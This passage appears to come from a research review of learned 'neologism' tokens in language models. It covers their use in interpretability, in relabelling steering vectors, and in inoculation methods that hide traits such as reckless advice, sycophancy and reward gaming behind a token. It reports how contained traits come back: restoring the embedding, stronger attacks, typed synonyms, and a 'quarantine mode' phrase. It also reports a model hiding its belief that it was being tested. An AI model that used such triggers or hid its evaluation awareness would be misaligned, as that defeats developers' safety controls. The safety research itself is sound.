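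*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reports the same difficulty with methods in which one model describes another's internal activations in words. On some tasks, the descriptions seemed to add nothing to what the describing model could work out from the other model's input. A suitable control for neologisms would be to have Gemini write its instruction using only ordinary responses produced with the new word, with no questions about the word's meaning, and see whether that instruction worked just as well.

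*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) includes a related control. It trains a few tokens to help a frozen model find objects in images, asks the model to describe the objects, and condenses the descriptions into a prompt. It then repeats the procedure without the trained tokens and credits the tokens only with the difference in results. The neologism survey also has a version without the new word, but Gemini reads its answers together with the others, and nobody scores them separately.

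The concepts in the neologism study may also have been unusually easy to describe. Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, trained a dedicated model to translate soft prompts, each 20 embeddings long, into English. When the English translations replaced the soft prompts, they kept 32% of the performance on average. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 83%, because the measures differ. But the soft prompts covered much more varied tasks than writing short or flattering answers, and many of those tasks were harder to describe in a sentence.

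### Traces of the starting word

If training leaves much of the starting word's meaning in place, Gemma may give synonyms of that word when asked for synonyms of the new one. This would explain many of its odd synonyms more simply than a private machine vocabulary would.

Hewitt and colleagues initialized the new words for long text, short text and single sentences from "accurate", and the other four from "single". Gemma's synonyms for the short-text word were "exact", "precise", "accurate", "identical" and "corresponding". Its synonyms for the word for frequent use of "like" were "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone". Each list includes the word used for initialization. In one survey reply about the single-sentence word, Gemma gave an example of an "accurate" answer.

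This interpretation is based on the paper's tables and isn't stated in the paper. It fits some lists better than others. The synonyms for long text clearly no longer resemble "accurate". Those for flattery, such as "unmatched", "unrivaled" and "unique", look like a blend of "single" and praise. For wrong answers, "small", "tiny" and "mini" are hard to explain either way.

Where the explanation does fit, it changes how to interpret the plug-in scores. "Exact" closed 36% of the gap for short text, but the starting word, "accurate", closed 27%. Most of the effect of "exact" was therefore available before any training, and its score may reflect how Gemma treats requests for accuracy more than it reflects the neologism. One could test this by training the same concept from several starting words and checking whether the synonyms change.

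Park and colleagues got more sensible synonyms from Mistral 7B. For ~short, the model gave "brief", "fleeting" and "succinct", and for ~kidmode, "childlike", "innocent" and "simple". These are close to what a person would choose, though "fleeting" describes a short time rather than a short answer. The replies for ~short also showed a trace of its starting word, "general", with two of them likening its meaning to "average".

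Mistral's longer descriptions were mostly right as well. It described ~kidmode answers as simple, clear and easy for children to understand. But when asked in the survey for an instruction that would produce ~short answers, Mistral twice suggested taking a deep breath and focusing on the present moment. Park and colleagues condensed the replies into instructions, as in the original study, but their results include no plug-in scores for these instructions.

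Mistral also occasionally made up words while describing ~kidmode, including "Mutexpoitary" and "Poornessily". It explained the second as making things simple and easy for everyone to understand. Park and colleagues consider whether the model was building a new word from familiar parts, with "poor" meaning unadorned. Their other explanation seems more likely. They had allowed the model to produce the neologism but never trained it to do so, so it may have been trying to write "~kidmode" and failing. In that case, the invented words are errors, and their meaning comes from the explanation around them.

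### Recognising a concept without naming it

*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) tested more directly what a model knows about its new word. It used three models of 27 to 32 billion parameters (Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-4-31B and OLMo-3.1-32B), roughly seven or eight times the size of the Gemma model in the original study. It mainly aimed to limit the spread of bad behaviour learned in training, so the new words stood for traits such as giving reckless advice about extreme sports.

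Africa and Holmes also trained the words differently, adding questions about each word to the requests for a "~concept answer". Some questions required the model to judge whether a response contained the trait, or which of two responses contained more of it. Others required it to name the behaviour, and the right answer was the new word. So that the model could give this answer, they also trained the numbers it uses to produce the word, which Hewitt and colleagues had not trained.

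The models scored between 93% and 100% on both recognising the trait and comparing two responses, for every word except the one for harassment. Producing the right word for a trait was harder. Qwen and OLMo scored between 69% and 100% on the words for reckless sports advice, reckless financial advice and cheating on coding tests, while Gemma scored between 44% and 65% on the sports and finance words. The comparison somewhat favours recognition, because a yes-or-no question is easier to guess and recognition questions had double weight in training. But Gemma's low scores show that a model can reliably recognise a behaviour and often fail to produce the word for it.

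Africa and Holmes then asked each model what the sports word meant, taking 90 one-word answers before any further training. For comparison, they asked the same questions about an untrained copy of "thing", the starting word. The table lists the most common answers and how often each appeared.

| Model | Untrained copy of "thing" | Trained word for reckless sports advice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | object 77, item 8, entity 4 | imbalance 24, slight 6, risky 4, wrong 4, careless 3, negligence 3 |
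| Gemma | object 90 | understand 30, lied 19, succeed 14, lie 4, occurred 3 |
| OLMo | object 58, entity 27, item 5 | entity 20, object 16, thing 8, unknown 7, meta 6 |

Qwen was partly right, although only 10 of its 90 answers were "risky", "careless" or "negligence". Gemma's answers were unrelated to danger or sport. OLMo gave much the same answers as it did for the untrained copy, and the trained embedding had stayed close to that of "thing", with a cosine similarity of 0.77 (1 would mean the same direction).

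The OLMo result supports the suspicion about starting words, since a model can learn a new use for a word and still describe it by its old meaning. Gemma's descriptions failed differently. Its word had moved well away from "thing", but its answers gave no clue to the new meaning. Both models could use the word to tell reckless advice from safe advice. They gave single-word answers without a prefilled opening, so this test is closer to the synonym lists than to the long survey, and fuller descriptions might have been better.

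In a pilot experiment more directly relevant to the original method, Africa and Holmes trained words for three concepts in smaller Qwen models (4 and 9 billion parameters). A word had to separate responses with the trait from those without it, scoring at least 0.80 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model also had to choose the same response in at least 60% of comparisons when the order of the two responses was swapped. Words trained with questions generally met both requirements. Words trained only on "Give me a ~concept answer", as in the original study, failed in 11 of 12 combinations of model, concept and training loss.

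The test favours words whose training included similar questions. The pilot also didn't measure whether the words that failed could steer the model, so it doesn't show directly that they worked as triggers. But in the earlier experiments, this kind of training usually produced strong control. Together, the results suggest that a word can reliably trigger a behaviour even when the model can't use that word to identify the behaviour.

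This makes sense because the training rewards an embedding for making the chosen responses more probable. When every example has the form "Give me a ~concept answer", nothing requires the embedding to work in a question or a definition. Many different embeddings may raise those probabilities, and some may have no sensible reading in English. *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) had similarly proposed that a soft prompt could perform a task almost perfectly while its nearest ordinary words described something unrelated.

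Africa and Holmes trained words that worked as labels for a behaviour but were weak at causing it. They tested this by using the words alone as a system prompt, the standing instruction a model receives before a conversation. In Qwen, this multiplied the odds of a reckless answer over a safe one by only about two to five, and in Gemma it had no effect. An English description of the trait multiplied the odds by at least 50. The original neologisms, by contrast, did cause behaviours, but Gemma often described those behaviours badly.

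Hewitt has described the early experiments as a way to see how far a neologism behaves like a word in general rather than "a binary flag". On this evidence, that depends on the training. He also acknowledges that nobody yet knows under what conditions models can describe what they have learned, and suggests that describing a concept may be harder when it is less closely tied to particular words. That would be a serious limitation, because people most need a model to explain the concepts they can't already put into words.

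## Uses of learned words in interpretability and safety training

Researchers have since used learned words in interpretability and safety training. In interpretability, a model describes a new word so that people can find out what a steering vector represents, which only works if the description is good. In safety training, a new word acts as a label that keeps a harmful trait contained, and it can do this even if the model cannot describe the word.

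### Finding out what a steering vector represents

A steering vector is a direction in a model's activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next. Researchers change what the model writes by adding this vector to its activations as it generates text.

One common way to build a vector for "evil" is to have the model answer the same questions twice, once under prompts that ask for evil answers and once normally, and subtract one average from the other:

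v = (average activation on evil answers) − (average activation on normal answers).

Whatever the two sets of answers share cancels out. To steer the model, researchers replace each activation h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. The projection of an activation onto the vector, (h · v)/‖v‖, measures how far the activation lies in the supposed direction of evil, so a developer could also use v to monitor whether a model is drifting that way.

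Subtraction keeps every difference between the two sets, including unintended ones. If the evil answers are also gloomier or more theatrical, v will partly encode those traits too. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) also reports that steering vectors work on average, but that their effects vary from sample to sample and are unreliable for many behaviours.

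A 2026 study used neologism learning to check what three steering vectors meant to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba. The vectors stood for evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination. The evil vector worked well by the usual test, in which another model scores the steered answers. They averaged 92.89 out of 100 for evil.

The simplest way to learn what the vector means is to ask the model while steering it, but the replies were somewhat incoherent. Broader research on introspection also gives reason for caution about this approach. In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) reviews a year of experiments in which researchers inject a concept into a model's activations and ask the model whether it notices anything. He calls the results "fairly messy" and argues that other factors can explain much of what looks like introspection.

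The study therefore trained a neologism, using the steered answers as the chosen responses and normal answers as the rejected ones. The new word could then be used in an ordinary prompt, with nothing added to Qwen's activations. When asked about the word in many different ways, Qwen described something like masochistic existential dread, with evil in a minor role. It described the word for sycophancy mainly as warmth, with synonyms including "crush" and "smitten", and the word for hallucination as mysticism. By contrast, when a neologism was trained on the original evil answers, which Qwen had written under a prompt instead of the vector, Qwen described it simply as evil.

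Models describe their new words too unreliably for this to prove much by itself. A follow-up test provides better evidence. Qwen was told to be "dreadful but not evil" in an ordinary prompt, without the new word or the vector, and an unmodified copy of the model then read the answers. The activations for these answers aligned with the evil vector about as strongly as those for the steered answers, yet the answers scored only 18.71 for evil. One answer, on how to become powerful, described the pursuit of power as "a grim mirage".

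"Warm but not sycophantic" answers also aligned with the sycophancy vector, but their sycophancy score was 55.37, compared with 89.13 for steered answers. Mystical answers likewise aligned with the hallucination vector, but without a large drop in the hallucination score. They tended to correct a false claim and then play along with it, which the judge counted as hallucination.

The study concludes that the evil vector was mislabelled and is better understood as a dread vector, which brings out evil when the model expresses the dread freely. This seems right for monitoring, since a monitor built on the vector might flag gloomy poetry. It is less convincing for steering, because adding the vector did make Qwen's answers evil. The neologism that Qwen described as dread also made its answers evil, with a score of 80.21, which someone who had read only the description would probably not have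 expected.

The "dreadful but not evil" answers also came from one detailed prompt, while the evil answers used to build the vector came from five much plainer ones, and the extra detail may itself have strengthened the effect. When the study used an equally detailed prompt for "evil but not dreadful", those answers aligned with the vector only slightly less than the "dreadful but not evil" ones. The vector therefore looks more like a mixture of evil and dread than dread alone.

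In the online discussion, one reader also objected that the answers used to build the vector were never realistic examples of evil, because they sounded like someone playing a villain, while people who do evil mostly talk like anyone else. Another noted that a projection reduces thousands of numbers to one, so two sets of answers can have the same projection and differ in almost every other way. For this reader, the main lessons were that steering vectors pick up a lot of unintended meaning and that it is hard to train a neologism that a model will describe faithfully.

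The first objection bears on a dispute with the position paper. In the study's interpretation, Hewitt and colleagues hold that steering needs less scrutiny for miscommunication because it works on concepts that people and models already share. The study's results count against this view, since "evil" is a very familiar concept and the vector still captured something else. They fit much better with the position paper's warning that a familiar label makes it easy to stop investigating. But people could correct the labels with ordinary English words, "dread" and "warmth", and if the training text was theatrical, the error came from the researchers' examples rather than from a concept foreign to people.

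Finding the error didn't strictly require a neologism, since a person or a second model might have noticed the dread by reading the steered answers. The study didn't compare the neologism's description with one written by such a reader, a control that the earlier self-verbalization experiments also lacked. The neologism did supply a good guess, which the follow-up test could then check.

A vector may not always have a single right label. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one vector that steers a model towards four different tasks, depending on which of four strengths he uses. What that vector represents therefore depends on the strength, α. He also trained two vectors that each steer towards their own task but, when added together, steer towards an unrelated third. These results show that one successful test at one strength isn't enough to justify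 a label. They don't show that the evil vector's meaning changes with strength, because Hewitt trained his vectors to behave this way and accepts that other directions may be simpler.

Other methods put activations into words without training a new word for each concept. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe an activation in English and another to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both models for accurate reconstruction. This is a stricter test of a description than plug-in evaluation, because the text must contain enough information to recover the activation. Anthropic used the method when auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model seemed to believe it was being tested but didn't say so.

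Even so, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the training explicitly rewards faithful descriptions. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, warn that when a model describes an activation, familiar word associations can override what the activation contains. Their method scores candidate phrases against the activation, then swaps one concept's representation for another's and checks whether the model's answer changes as expected. The "dreadful but not evil" prompt served as a similar check in the Qwen study, and both checks matter more than how fluent the description is.

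### Hiding a harmful trait behind a word

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as reckless advice about extreme sports, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions. Developers can't always avoid such examples, because the same data may also teach something useful. Inoculation prompting limits the damage with little extra effort. During training, developers put an instruction such as "You give dangerous extreme sports advice." before every bad example. The model learns to associate the bad behaviour with the instruction, and shows much less of it when the instruction is removed. Anthropic has used the technique in training Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

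Its weakness is that the instruction is ordinary English. Anyone who types it, or something close to it, can bring the trait back.

Africa and Holmes replace the instruction with a word that users can't type. They first train a new token's embedding with the model frozen, using about a thousand pairs of answers with and without the trait. They then fine-tune the model on 5,000 examples, about half of them clean. Every bad example has the token alone as its system prompt, and the clean ones have other prompts. They remove the token's embedding before releasing the model. If a user types the token's name, the software splits it into ordinary tokens, so the trained embedding never reaches the model.

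The training answers on the main tasks also included historical background, which the models were supposed to keep, as a check that they still learned something useful. The table compares the new token with a strong version of inoculation prompting that uses an English label and mixes in clean examples. The misalignment figures come from eight open-ended questions unrelated to the training topic, asked under the English label or a close variant.

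| Task and model | Misaligned, English-label training | Misaligned, new-token training | Historical background, English-label training | Historical background, new-token training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports, Qwen | 32.1% | 0.1% | 96.2% | 98.5% |
| Sports, Gemma | 19.5% | 5.6% | 77.0% | 89.2% |
| Sports, OLMo | 12.2% | 1.0% | 48.5% | 48.8% |
| Finance, Qwen | 32.3% | 0.4% | 89.5% | 98.5% |
| Finance, Gemma | 26.5% | 3.5% | 75.3% | 75.3% |
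| Finance, OLMo | 2.7% | 0.2% | 47.2% | 26.5% |

These are large reductions, and the two methods led to similar amounts of dangerous advice when the prompt didn't include the label. However, OLMo's answers on finance lost much of their historical background, and on a medical task only 14.8% of its answers kept it, compared with 54.7% after training with the English label.

The method also worked on a task that taught models to game the way their answers were scored, but it failed on sycophancy and harassment. On the sycophancy task, Qwen trained with the new token affirmed users' wrong answers 27.4% of the time with no label present, barely below the 29.8% without inoculation, while training with an English label reduced the rate to 17.7%. Blocking access to a label does not help if the model already shows the trait without it. On the harassment task, the English label was a request for a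 mean and disrespectful reply. Most of the models would obey it even before fine-tuning, and those trained with the new token obeyed it more than those trained with the English label.

When the method works, it hides the trait rather than deleting it. The trait returned when Africa and Holmes put the token's embedding back. They suggest this could be useful, since a developer might want to keep a dangerous but useful ability, such as knowledge of cyberattacks, for trusted users. However, security then depends on keeping everyone else from accessing the label, and stronger attacks recovered part of the trait in two of the three models.

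Another method, gradient routing, sends what the model learns from the harmful examples into separate parameters, which the developer then deletes. It usually contained the trait better, but on the sports task Gemma included historical background in only 13% of its answers, compared with 89% with the new token. The new token may therefore be the better choice when keeping the useful part of the data matters more than containing the trait, if the developer can identify the harmful examples. How well a token works also depends partly on luck. On a coding task, four tokens trained in the same way on Qwen let through between 4% and 14% of the bad behaviour, and Africa and Holmes found no reliable way to predict which would work best.

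### Why a poorly described word can still work

Learned words for reckless sports advice largely prevented people from eliciting the trait in Gemma and OLMo by typing its English label, but the models' most common descriptions of those words were unrelated to danger or sport.

The new word does need training. When Africa and Holmes used an untrained copy of "thing" as the label, typing "thing" brought the trait back in Qwen and Gemma almost as strongly as the token itself. But a meaning that people can recognise seems to be a drawback, because a label closer to ordinary language is easier for a user to reach. When they started the new word from "dangerous" instead of "thing", Gemma's misalignment under the English label rose to 23%. Training the English label itself on the same pairs of answers made it a stronger trigger, raising misaligned answers from 17.9% to 25.7% on average across sports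 and finance.

An attempt to define the token through written explanations ran into this problem. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (September 2026), O'Brien, Young and colleagues added a "quarantine" token to Nvidia's 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model during midtraining, a stage between initial training and fine-tuning. The model read 300 million tokens of synthetic documents about AI systems that misbehave in a special context marked by the token and behave well everywhere else. The researchers then taught it to hold a conversation, fine-tuned it on risky advice under system prompts that placed it in the quarantine context, and tested it without the token. This training changed all the model's weights, so it is not neologism learning in the strict sense.

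Without the token, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model fine-tuned with the same prompts but not trained on the documents. Misbehaviour on a broader set of tests fell from 41% to 17%. The model also kept harmless habits from the fine-tuning data, such as answering in German. But ordinary inoculation prompting did better on risky advice and about as well on the broader tests, with far less work. In one reinforcement-learning experiment, midtraining contained the trait more consistently, though prompting did better when the training also rewarded following instructions.

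The results also depended on the set-up. In a separate series of runs, the rate of risky advice was lowest, at 26%, with 300 million tokens of documents, and rose to 38% with six times as many. The same method was ineffective in a 30-billion-parameter model and had mixed results in a 550-billion-parameter one. Some of the benefit may not have come from the documents' meaning, because documents about a context in which an AI relates everything to baking also reduced misalignment, though by less.

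A plain-English instruction could also increase risky advice without the token. After the harmful fine-tuning, telling the model that it was in "quarantine mode" raised the rate of risky advice from 21% to 51%. The same sentence had no such effect before the fine-tuning.

Midtraining may have been weaker because O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning prompts put the token inside English sentences. When Africa and Holmes added their own token to an English label, the trait stayed attached to the English, and Gemma's misalignment under that label was 28%. Africa and Holmes suggest instead that midtraining lacked a step that binds the trait to the token during fine-tuning. That can't be quite right, because O'Brien and colleagues did fine-tune on harmful examples under prompts containing the token.

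O'Brien and colleagues also asked their models for synonyms of the quarantine token and replaced it with the most common ones. After reinforcement learning, the synonyms often brought out the bad behaviour, though the effect's strength varied widely between runs. This would count as a success in plug-in evaluation, but it is a containment failure because a user can type those words. For the tokens that Africa and Holmes trained for sports and finance, the models' own synonyms did not bring their activations close to the state that the label produced.
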